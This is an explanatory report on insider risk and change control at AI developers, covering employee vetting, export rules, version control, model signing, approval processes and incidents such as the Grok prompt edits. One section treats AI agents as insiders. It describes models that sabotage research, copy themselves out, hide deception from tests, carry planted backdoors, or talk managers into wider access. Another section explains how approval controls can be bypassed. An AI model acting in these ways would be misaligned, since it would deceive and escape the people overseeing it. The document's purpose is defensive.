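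Better figures would be difficult to collect. A company would have to know about insiders nobody has caught to measure how many dangerous people a check misses, and would have to hire the people the check flagged and see what they did to measure false alarms. Companies could at least study proven cases to learn which warning signs existed at the time of hiring and which appeared later.

### Linwei Ding at Google

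Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026), he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips, networks and software of the supercomputers on which Google trains its large AI models.

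In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, 2026). He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

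A background check when Google hired Ding in 2019 would probably have found little. He had come to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and then worked for several Silicon Valley companies. The thefts began in 2022, and the Chinese ventures that prosecutors described date from 2022 and 2023. A review of foreign ties would have shown that he was a Chinese national, but many colleagues who stole nothing were also Chinese nationals.

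A later background check could have found much more. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* (2026) sets out the prosecutors' account. In late 2022 Ding visited a young Chinese technology company that had offered him a job as chief technology officer. The next year he founded his own company in China. He told Google about neither. While he was in China promoting his own company, he had an intern use his Google badge so that he would appear to be at the office.

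A yearly declaration of outside interests would have been a weak control by itself, because it would have depended on his honesty. Google could have learned more from automatic checks. One program could have raised an alert when confidential files went to a personal account, and another could have compared his badge use in California with the locations of his logins.

Limiting access might have done even more. Ding's lawyers argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury convicted him, but if the lawyers were right about the access, Google was relying on a very large number of people to be trustworthy, and the base-rate example suggests how unsafe that is.

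### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

OpenAI hired Abdulrahman Alfozan as an engineer in July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint against him. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan hid it there. According to the complaint, he had no authority to attend meetings in that room, and cameras had recorded him near it on several earlier dates. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case is still before the court.

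The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He is charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors said in a filing on 23 November that they had found dozens of recordings from OpenAI on his computer and that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to that government.

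Prosecutors have also said they know of no evidence that he committed espionage, stole trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, though one told the court that the defendant had trade-secret material on his computer. The judge granted bail on 24 November and said there was "no spy story" at that point, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The trial is due to begin on 20 January, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

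Whatever the court decides, the case illustrates how little a background check at hiring may reveal. Alfozan's record would reassure most employers. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports a degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and five years at Meta.

A review of foreign ties would have found more. Metz and Mekelburg, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* (2026), report that the staffer had travelled between the United States and Saudi Arabia 20 times in five years, according to his lawyers. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family was trying to recruit him for an AI project there. If the recruiting began after July 2025, no check at hiring could have found it. The travel could have prompted a closer look, but about four trips a year is normal for someone with family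 in another country.

OpenAI found the device because a specialist security team swept the room, a control that detects breaches after they occur. OpenAI told Forlini that it then restricted Alfozan's access to its systems and parts of its offices, suspended his network access and put him on leave while it coordinated with the FBI. But prosecutors allege that he got into the same conference room on 5 October. Forlini calls this a continued breakdown in security. If the allegation is true, OpenAI failed to enforce an access limit on someone it already suspected, and better vetting would not have fixed that.

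OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. A listening device in a meeting room also shows that grading people only by their access to computer files leaves a gap. Executives discuss plans, partnerships and technical progress aloud, and anyone who can enter the building may be able to get near them.

### The limits that the law sets

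Many frontier developers are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act governs background reports that an employer buys from an outside firm. According to Just Security, the employer must tell the applicant in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and let the applicant ask for a copy of the report.

Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a US Senate committee that these disclosure duties can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. A company that suspects an applicant of working for an intelligence service does not want to reveal to the applicant how it formed that suspicion. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation about access, or that Congress could exempt a narrow set of AI jobs from the disclosure rules.

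Either change would make mistakes harder to correct. In the base-rate example, 100 of the 103 people with flags were harmless. Some of those flags would come from errors that the person could quickly clear up, such as being confused with someone of the same name. If employees may not see their own reports, someone independent of the investigators needs to review them on the employees' behalf. The risk is greater with continuing vetting, which a company could misuse against staff who raise safety concerns.

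Export law adds a second constraint. When a company in the United States shows controlled technology to a foreign person, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, even if it happens inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it may require a licence. AI models make the rule harder to apply because they can generate controlled information that no one had stored. For example, an employee who tests whether an unreleased model will help with a chemical weapon could receive such information in its answer.

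Makers of chips, aircraft and weapons have handled deemed exports for decades with technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. The US Commerce Department looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security recommends that AI developers adapt these plans by logging employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, since a log of opened files would miss information that a model generates on request.

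Some staff would still need licences. Each application covers one person, and the company must keep that person away from the controlled work until the government decides. Existing exceptions let companies share certain technology with nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, and the stricter arms-export rules normally bar licences for them. Just Security therefore accepts that developers may have to exclude some employees from tests that draw out information about weapons, while letting them use the models for other work.

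### The June 2026 export order and the argument over foreign researchers

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, in the United States or elsewhere, access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It also had to cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, and Anthropic began to restore access.

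The order was almost the opposite of graded vetting, because it applied equally to a researcher Anthropic had known for years and to a stranger abroad. A week earlier, a presidential memorandum had listed help with vetting staff among the ways security agencies could assist AI companies, which assumes that foreign staff can earn access.

The argument for restrictions is serious. Martin and Mercer judge that the most dangerous insiders are those recruited and directed by a capable outside power, and a state has more ways to pressure people whose relatives live under its control. Ding's case shows that a single employee can copy valuable secrets for a year. Since nobody can recall stolen weights, a company may reasonably accept many false alarms to prevent one theft.

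Excluding people by nationality is still a very inaccurate check. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 staff are from the country that worries the government most, and 3 of the 5 dangerous employees are among them. Excluding all 1,000 removes the same 3 people as the background check did, but it wrongly removes 997 others instead of about 100. It also leaves 2 dangerous people in place, and their colleagues may trust them more because of their nationality.

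The loss to an AI developer from such a ban would be severe. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad, and a count in which 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China. Many of these researchers could work elsewhere, and China recruits actively, so a ban meant to keep knowledge from a rival could lead researchers who have that knowledge to work for the rival.

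Past mistakes are another reason for caution. Under the China Initiative, the first Trump administration prosecuted American academics of Chinese origin, mostly without success according to The Wire China, a news magazine. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022. Investigators who start from someone's origin will find many innocent ties that look suspicious, as in the base-rate example.

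Export controls on foreign persons would also have missed both of the men described above, because US export rules do not count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons. Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, before his thefts began, and Alfozan has been one since 2020. Just Security's alternative is to judge people by their contacts and conduct and reserve the deepest checks for the most sensitive access. That policy could have applied to both men and is the better one on this evidence, although it would have helped with Ding only if the company had kept reviewing him after 2019.

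### Whether a company can vet an AI agent

AI agents can now hold much of the access that vetting is meant to protect. They read confidential files, write code and run programs, sometimes with the same permissions as an engineer. Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and note that the definition still works with "entity" in place of "person". The SL5 standard's *Threat Model* likewise treats models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company as a distinct kind of insider threat.

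Existing rules on insider risk mostly do not cover AI agents. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), a memorandum from an organisation that tests AI models for deception, points out that most American government policies on insider risk refer to persons or personnel, so an agency can follow them fully without examining an AI agent that has access to secret documents.

Some parts of a background check have rough equivalents:

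- To establish identity, a company can confirm that the files it runs are exactly those it tested, by comparing a short code computed from their contents. This is more reliable than checking a passport.
- In place of a work history, it can read the model's published test results and the developer's description of what the model is for. Martin and Mercer compare such a description to a CV.
- A criminal record would require someone to collect reports of harmful behaviour by each model. Martin and Mercer suggest that a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could do this.
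- For foreign ties, the closest equivalents are where the model came from, what data it learned from, and who shaped its behaviour afterwards.

Outsiders can influence a model even though it has no debts and no relatives they could threaten. For example, they can hide instructions in a document that an agent will read, and the agent may follow them.

The main advantage of vetting a model rather than a job applicant is that a company can test the model with thousands of realistic temptations. If a model does something seriously harmful in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, the chance of seeing this at least once is only about 10% in 1,000 test tasks, but about 95% in 30,000. The larger test matters because 5,000 agents that each carry out 20 tasks a day would produce the behaviour about ten times daily.

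The calculation assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does at work, which is the weakest point in vetting an AI agent. Martin and Mercer cite experiments in which researchers trained models to behave in covertly harmful ways, for example by changing their behaviour after a certain date, and in which some deception survived later attempts to train it away. A model that can tell when it is being tested could pass every test and still be dangerous. Human applicants also behave well at interviews, but their past conduct provides some evidence of how they act when they don't expect to be examined, whereas a newly trained model has no history to check.

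Apollo Research acknowledges that bad behaviour in artificial tests does not prove that a model will behave the same way in use. Tests can make a model look worse or better than it is in use, and nobody has good figures for how often this happens.

Base rates also work differently for AI agents than for employees. A check on 5,000 employees may miss 2 dangerous people, but the rest are harmless. If 5,000 agents are copies of one model, they all share its faults, so a single mistake in testing affects the whole workforce. Copies given different instructions or documents may behave differently, but the company can't count on their failures being independent.

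Approval also does not last, because the developer may update the model, staff may gradually rewrite its instructions, or an outsider may insert new ones into its inputs. Martin and Mercer warn that an agent might persuade a manager to widen its access by claiming that it needs more to do its work. A company would have to repeat the tests after each significant change, which for some agents means every few weeks.

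A company can vet an AI agent by examining it before granting access, but it has less reason to rely on the result than it does with an employee. Apollo Research recommends testing a model in the specific setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if the model evaded both. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different suppliers to check one another, and they urge extreme caution in deploying fully autonomous systems. For an agent with access to the weights, the most useful of these measures are those that work even if the company has misjudged the agent, such as a storage system that releases a copy only after two people approve.

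## Version control: knowing what changed and restoring an earlier state

Employees who pass every background check still make mistakes, and an AI agent may alter a file that has nothing to do with its task. The developer then has to find out what changed and restore the earlier version. *About Version Control*, a chapter in the manual for Git, the most widely used version control program, defines version control as a system that records changes to files over time so that people can recall specific versions later. A good record also includes who made each change, when and why. Version control is mainly a detective and corrective control, meaning that it helps staff find and undo bad changes but does not prevent them.

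### Backup, activity logs, approval and reproducibility

A backup is a copy that a company keeps elsewhere in case it loses the original. If an engineer edits a safety filter twice in one day, that night's backup contains only the latest version and doesn't record who changed it or why. Version control keeps both edits, with the author and reason for each. But a fire can destroy the whole history if it is stored on one server, so the history needs a backup too.

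An activity log lists events, such as who opened or edited a file and when. It can show that someone edited a filter on Tuesday, but it usually doesn't include what the filter contained on Monday, which people would need to restore it.

Change approval is the process of deciding whether a change may take effect. A company can have version control without change approval, and so record changes that nobody reviewed. It can also approve changes without recording them.

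Reproducibility means getting the same result by repeating the work. A developer may have every file from a training run and still get different weights when it retrains the model.

### Hashes and commits

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. The same contents always give the same code, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. In an example from Git's manual, a file containing the words "version 1" has a 40-character hash that begins 83baae. Changing the text to "version 2" gives a hash that begins 1f7a7a. Git stores both versions, each under its own hash. *Git's Core Data Model*, on jvns.ca, explains that a stored version never changes, so an edit always creates a new one.

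Git builds a history from these hashes in three layers:

1. It stores the contents of each file under their hash.
2. It lists the files in each folder with their names and hashes, and hashes the list. The hash of the top folder's list therefore identifies the exact state of the whole project.
3. It creates a commit, a small record containing that top hash, the author, the time, a message and the hash of the previous commit. The commit then gets a hash of its own.

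If someone secretly alters a file in commit 200 of a 500-commit project, the file's hash changes, which changes the folder's hash and then the hash of commit 200. Commit 201 contains the old hash of commit 200, so the forger has to rewrite commit 201 too, and so on through commit 500. Anyone who wrote down the original hash of commit 500 can detect the forgery by comparing its 40 characters with the new hash.

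Checking a hash exposes a forged history only if someone keeps the original hash where the forger cannot reach it. An administrator who controls the only copy of a project can replace its entire history. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, the function in the manual's example. A record meant to resist a determined forger therefore needs a newer function.

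A commit's hash does not prove who made the change. Mockus (2026) points out in *Claimed or Attested?*, a study of public code, that the author's name in a commit is free text that the person making it types in. An engineer could therefore make a change under a colleague's name.

### Weights and other large files

A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copies of every version on every engineer's computer would be slow to move and easy to steal. Developers can keep large files in a separate, guarded store and put a small pointer file in the version history. The pointer contains the large file's hash and location. To restore an old version, a program reads the pointer, fetches the file and checks that its hash matches the one in the pointer. An engineer can see which weights the company used on a given day without having permission to open them.

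A pointer that contains only a name, such as "latest model", is much less useful, because someone may later put a different file under that name. If someone deletes the stored file, the pointer proves that the file existed but cannot restore it.

A model usually consists of many files. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends listing a hash for each file, or for each portion of an extremely large file. Computers can calculate these hashes in parallel, and users can check only the files they need. A hash of the list then identifies the whole model.

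### What an AI developer has to version

*Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models and datasets, lists datasets, algorithms, models, configurations and software frameworks as machine learning products that people share. A company that serves a model to the public has more to record, because prompts, filters and server settings also affect the model's answers.

| What to version | What the record should include | What the company loses without it |
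|---|---|---|
| Training data | The documents, their sources and every filter applied | The ability to find a faulty or malicious document after training |
| Training code and settings | The reward, the random seeds and the versions of software libraries | An explanation of why two models differ |
| Weights | The released model and saved stages of its training | A working model to return to |
| System prompts | The full text in use at each moment | The ability to tell a change in the model from a change in its instructions |
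| Serving settings | The hardware, the software and the way the system picks words | The ability to find faults that arise after training |
| Tests and their graders | The questions and whatever marks the answers | A fair comparison between old and new scores |
| Safety filters | The rules or the filter model, and where each was switched on | The reason a harmful answer got through |
| Monitoring rules | The conditions that raise an alert | The ability to tell a quiet month from a looser rule |

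It is easy to forget to keep old versions of the grader, the system that scores a model's answers. Suppose a model refuses 97% of dangerous requests in March and its successor refuses 99% in June. If staff changed the grader in between, that change may account for the entire improvement. They can check by scoring March's answers with June's grader, provided they kept the answers.

Changes to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok altered its public answers in 2025, but system prompts are easy to overlook because they are short.

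Each release also needs one commit that records the exact version of everything in the table. If each item only has its own history, staff have to guess which prompt ran with which weights.

Published models often lack basic records. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined about 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, a public library of models. Only 7.1% declared their training datasets, and 29.6% named the model they were built on. These figures are weak evidence about frontier developers, which may keep internal records they don't publish. Most of the models also seem to have few users, since only 7.7% had received at least one "like".

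### Tracing a harmful answer

Suppose that on 14 March a chatbot tells a parent to give a toddler an adult dose of a painkiller, and the parent reports it. With complete records, the developer can work backwards:

1. The request log contains the exact question, the time and the number of the release that answered.
2. The commit for that release names the serving settings. Engineers confirm that the servers were using them and that the medical filter was on.
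3. The same commit names the system prompt. On 11 March someone had added an instruction to answer directly and leave out warnings. Staff ask the question 1,000 times with each prompt and get the dangerous dose 31 times with the new one and 12 times with the old one. The edit made the problem worse but did not create it.
4. Staff confirm from the hash that the servers had loaded the intended weights. They then try the previous model with the old prompt and get no dangerous doses in 1,000 answers, so the fault probably entered with the latest training.
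5. The record for the new weights names the training code and settings, which match those of the previous model except for the data.
6. Comparing the two data snapshots leaves 40,000 new documents to search. Among them are medical tables from which a cleaning program had removed the column headings, so adult doses appeared beside children's ages.

The developer can restore the previous prompt and weights that day, then fix the cleaning program and train again. It can also add the parent's question to its tests.

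Any missing record can break this trace. If someone corrected the medical tables in place, under the same file name, a hash in the pointer would show that the data had changed but could not recover the original. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret tampering with AI models, recommends storage that allows each file to be written only once, and a log of every filter and transformation. It cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion weights. Investigators would be unlikely to find so few documents if the original collection had not been preserved.

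Version control can miss settings edited by hand. An engineer who logs in to a server to fix an outage may change a value there and never record it. The commit then contains a value that the server was not using, so investigators may rule out the real cause of an incident. Banerjee and Aarne propose regularly checking the weights on live servers against a reference hash. A developer could run the same check on prompts and settings, which would also detect a malicious swap.

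Training the same model twice from the same code and data usually gives different weights, partly because thousands of chips do not always add numbers in the same order. Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who cannot reproduce a training run may struggle to rule out foul play. Checking hashes during training does not help much because the weights keep changing, so there is no fixed reference to compare them with. A developer therefore has to save the weights themselves at intervals, as checkpoints.

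Checkpoints take up so much space that companies are tempted to delete them. Saving a two-terabyte checkpoint at every step of a 100,000-step training run would take 200,000 terabytes, not counting the other information that Banerjee and Aarne would like to record. Saving one every 1,000 steps would take 200 terabytes and still narrow a fault down to a stretch of 1,000 steps. Each checkpoint is also another copy of a valuable model that could be stolen, so stored checkpoints need the same protection as the final weights.

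### Searching many changes for one cause

Staff often know only that answers have become worse since last month. If the developer made 1,000 changes in that time, engineers can test the version halfway through for the fault, then repeat the search in the half that contains the cause. About ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Finding a fault that appears in only 1 of every 100 answers takes more work. With 700 answers from a faulty version, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. Ten tests would take 7,000 answers, which a computer can generate and mark quickly if staff know what to look for.

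This method assumes a single fault that starts at one change and then behaves consistently. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic had three overlapping faults, one of which came and went unpredictably.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why its Claude models gave worse answers in August and early September. Sonnet, Opus and Haiku in the table below are Claude models.

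| Fault | Start | Known effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Corrected routing from 4 September |
| A wrong setting produced stray characters, such as Thai script in English answers | 25 August | Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Earlier setting restored on 2 September |
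| New code for choosing words set off a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Earlier code restored, from 4 September |

The routing fault affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers sent many more to the wrong servers. The worst hour was on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted. Some had much more trouble than others because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same wrong server. Customers who used Claude through Amazon were affected less, with a peak of 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and those who used it through Google were hardly affected. Anthropic gave no such percentages for the other two faults.

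The history of the compiler fault goes back to December 2024, when engineers added a workaround because the system sometimes dropped the most probable next word. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had also been hiding. The same request could work once and fail the next time, depending on seemingly unrelated conditions such as whether debugging tools were switched on.

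Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its scores stayed within their normal variation. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, and together they looked like chance. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, which made the faults harder to reproduce. To trace answers, a developer has to keep some record of requests, but users have good reasons to want that record kept small and access to it restricted.

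User complaints began in early August, and by the end of the month there were enough for Anthropic to open an investigation. Patterns in the reports helped engineers separate the faults. For the compiler fault, they wrote a short program that reproduced the error and sent it to the engineers responsible for that part of the compiler. On 12 September Anthropic announced on its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and deployed a remedy for each. Engineers could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 but restored the earlier code there as a precaution.

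Keeping earlier versions helped with the repair. Anthropic removed the stray-character fault by undoing one change, much as OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that year by returning to an earlier version. But the faulty setting had already been live for eight days. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, and nobody at first connected the two. A list of changes is of little use in such a case unless someone compares it with the signs of trouble. Anthropic has since added a test for stray characters and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. The account is the company's own, but its embarrassing details make it fairly credible.

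All three faults arose in the infrastructure that serves the models. A developer that versioned only its weights would have found nothing wrong.

### Signed records of origin

A hash can show that a file has changed, but not where it came from. A digital signature, made with a secret key, links the file to the key's holder. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed exactly these contents. A signed record of which source files and build system produced a program is often called provenance.

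SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of standards for such records. At Build Level 2, a hosted service builds the program and signs the record. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build cannot affect another or reach the signing key.

SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes an attack on 11 May 2026 against TanStack, a family of programming tools. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack, and TanStack's automatic checks ran the code with the project's own permissions. The code put files in a shared store, and the release process later loaded them. This let the attacker take a signing credential from the computer's memory during the release process and publish 84 malicious releases of 42 packages. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the name of Mistral AI, a French AI developer.

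The malicious TanStack releases had valid signatures and accurate records that named the correct project and release process, so a customer who checked them would have found nothing wrong. The SLSA project argues that a Level 3 build system would have prevented the attack. It is defending its own standard, but the argument is sound, since Level 3 explicitly forbids one build from planting files in a store that another uses. Level 3 would not have corrected the permissions that let the attacker in. A simpler check might also have caught the attack within minutes, because new packages appeared even though both release runs had failed.

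Signing works in a similar way for models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) introduced a free tool that signs models of any format and size. According to NVIDIA's instructions, a user downloads the model, its signature and the publisher's certificate, and the tool checks whether they match. Users who run this check can detect whether a website distributing the model has altered it.

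CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as soon as possible after training, because an insider could tamper with it before publication. A signature can also cover claims about how the developer made the model or how it scored on a test, but it does not make those claims true or the model safe. A developer that unknowingly trains on malicious data will put a valid signature on a compromised model.

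Use of these methods is growing but uneven. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle, another model library, has also integrated the system. For ordinary software, PyPI (2025), the main public library of Python packages, reports that 17% of the year's uploads included a signed statement of this kind.

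Mockus found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion public commits, but this includes changes that people made through the web pages of GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, which signs them automatically. Only 0.74% of commit authors had signed with a key of their own. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) excluded automatic signatures and bots from its sample and found that 9.65% of the remaining commits were correctly signed. Both studies cover public projects. A frontier developer can require signatures from everyone who changes its private code, and has a stronger reason to do so.

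### What restoring an earlier version cannot undo

Restoring an earlier version of an AI system changes only what it does next. It does not retrieve weights that someone has copied or help a parent who has already followed a chatbot's bad advice.

Restoring an earlier version can also bring back old problems. Last month's filter may lack a rule that staff added last week to block a new attack, so engineers need to check what else they would remove by restoring it. Repairs can take time to reach everyone. Anthropic began deploying its routing correction on 4 September but did not finish on its own platform until 16 September.

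Restoring an earlier version quickly matters most for AI agents, because they take actions as well as answer questions. The 5,000 agents in the vetting example did something seriously harmful about ten times a day. Suppose the cause is a faulty update, and each harm is the deletion of a customer's only copy of a file. Restoring the old version stops the deletions but does not recover the files, so customers lose about 10 files if the developer restores it after one day and about 80 if it takes eight days.

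## Review and approval of changes

Change approval requires named people to review and accept a change before it takes effect. This makes it a preventive control, whereas restoring an earlier version limits harm that has already begun.

Even a perfect record of changes does not prevent harmful ones, because Git stores a commit that deletes a safety filter in the same way as one that corrects a spelling mistake. When OpenAI researchers mistakenly flipped the sign of a reward, an exact record of the change would have helped them find the mistake the next morning, but it would not have stopped the training from running all night.

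Approval involves two separate judgements. A reviewer checks whether a change does what its author claims, and an approver decides whether the company should make it. For example, a reviewer may confirm that a new system prompt makes answers shorter, but the safety team may still reject it because the shorter answers leave out medical warnings.

### From proposal to release

Suppose an engineer wants to add that instruction about shorter answers to a chatbot's system prompt. A full approval process has these steps:

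1. She makes the change on a separate copy, so the live prompt stays as it is, and explains what she changed, why, and how to undo it. Programmers call such a proposal a pull request, and they call adding it to the main version merging.
2. Automated tests run on the proposal. One might put 5,000 stored questions to the model with the old prompt and the new one, and block the change if dangerous answers become more common.
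3. A second person reads the change and the test results, looking for problems the tests don't cover, such as a conflict with another instruction.
4. The owner of the affected part approves or refuses the change. For a system prompt, this might be the team responsible for safety policy.
5. The company releases the change gradually, perhaps to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and stops if something goes wrong.
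6. In an emergency, an engineer makes the repair at once and someone else reviews it afterwards.

Gradual release limits the damage from faults that everyone missed. If a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day and the edit makes 1 in 10,000 of them dangerous, releasing it to everyone produces 1,000 dangerous answers on the first day, compared with 10 if it goes to 1% of users. But someone then has to notice those 10 among 100,000 answers. Anthropic's routing fault at first affected a similarly small share of requests and went undetected for weeks.

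Attackers can get in through the automated tests, as they did in the TanStack attack. A company should therefore test unreviewed changes on machines that hold no credentials and cannot affect a release.

Emergency changes are the easiest part of the process to abuse, because anyone in a hurry can call a change urgent. A company can count its emergency changes and list those still unreviewed after a day. If a third of all changes are labelled emergencies, the approval rule no longer works.

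### Protected branches and two-person approval

Companies can use a protected branch to enforce a written approval rule in software instead of relying on staff to remember it. A branch is one line of versions in a project, and companies usually build their releases from a main branch. When they protect this branch, the server rejects direct edits and accepts a pull request only if it meets set conditions, such as passing the tests and having approval from the listed owners.

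An approval has to apply only to the exact contents the reviewer saw. Otherwise an author could get a harmless change approved and add a harmful line before merging it. GitHub can cancel earlier approvals when the author adds to the change, and a hash can identify the approved version.

Two-person approval prevents anyone from putting a change into effect alone, which protects against one person's mistakes and against one dishonest insider. If 5 of 5,000 staff are dangerous, as in the earlier example, a dangerous author has a 4 in 4,999 chance, about 0.08%, of being randomly assigned a dangerous approver. That protection disappears if authors can choose an accomplice, and it weakens if they can choose a friend who approves everything. Even an honest approver may not understand the change.

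AI agents make it harder to tell how many people have checked a change. If an agent writes a change under its own account at an engineer's request, and the engineer then approves it, the system may record two participants although only one person was involved. A company that wants two people involved has to require approval from someone other than the person who instructed the agent.

Administrators and others with broad access can bypass a protected branch in several ways:

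- On GitHub, the protection rules do not bind administrators by default. Even where a company applies the rules to them, an administrator can switch the protection off, merge a change, and switch it on again.
- Someone with access to the live servers can edit the running prompt without touching the branch.
- One person may control two accounts and use the second to approve changes from the first.
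- An author can weaken a test in the same pull request that would otherwise fail it.

A company cannot abolish administrator rights, since someone has to repair the approval system when it breaks. But it can require a second administrator to agree before anyone changes the protection rules, and send a record of every bypass to a store that administrators cannot edit. It can also configure live servers to reject any version that did not come through the protected branch. This last measure is especially useful because it prevents direct editing, which the branch's rules do not cover.

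### The unapproved Grok edit of February 2025

In February 2025, users found an instruction in the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

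Babuschkin said the system was working as it should because xAI let anyone read the prompts. Public access helped people find the edit, but only after the edit had affected answers. He also wrote that the employee, who had come from OpenAI, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, quotes him as wishing the employee had "asked for confirmation" first.

An approval rule is ineffective if employees can choose whether to seek approval. A protected branch that required a second person's approval would probably have stopped this edit. Babuschkin called it "obviously not in line with our values", so an approver who shared his view would have refused it.

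### The edit of 14 May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account on X. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company also said someone had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes.

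By its own account, xAI had a review rule in May that one person could evade, so a second written rule would not have helped. The control most likely to have stopped the edit is a live system that rejects any prompt without a recorded approval, whoever sends it. If the person used administrator rights, xAI also needed to limit those rights or alert someone else whenever an administrator used them.

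xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, and it would add checks to prevent employees from changing a prompt without review. It would also set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The additional checks addressed the cause most directly. Publication and monitoring could only help people find the next bad edit sooner.

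### The failure of July 2025

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed Grok's published instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that the new text included an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The prompt also included an instruction to assume that media viewpoints were biased, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*.

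On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation. At about 11 pm on 7 July, xAI had updated code that fed into the Grok account, and the update unexpectedly restored old instructions. Engineers noticed the bad replies the next morning and ran experiments to find which instructions caused them. They identified three passages, one of which told Grok to reply to a post "just like a human" and keep it engaging. The passages led Grok to echo extremist views from the posts it was answering.

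The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account. xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring less than two months earlier, but said its investigation began only in the morning. It then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

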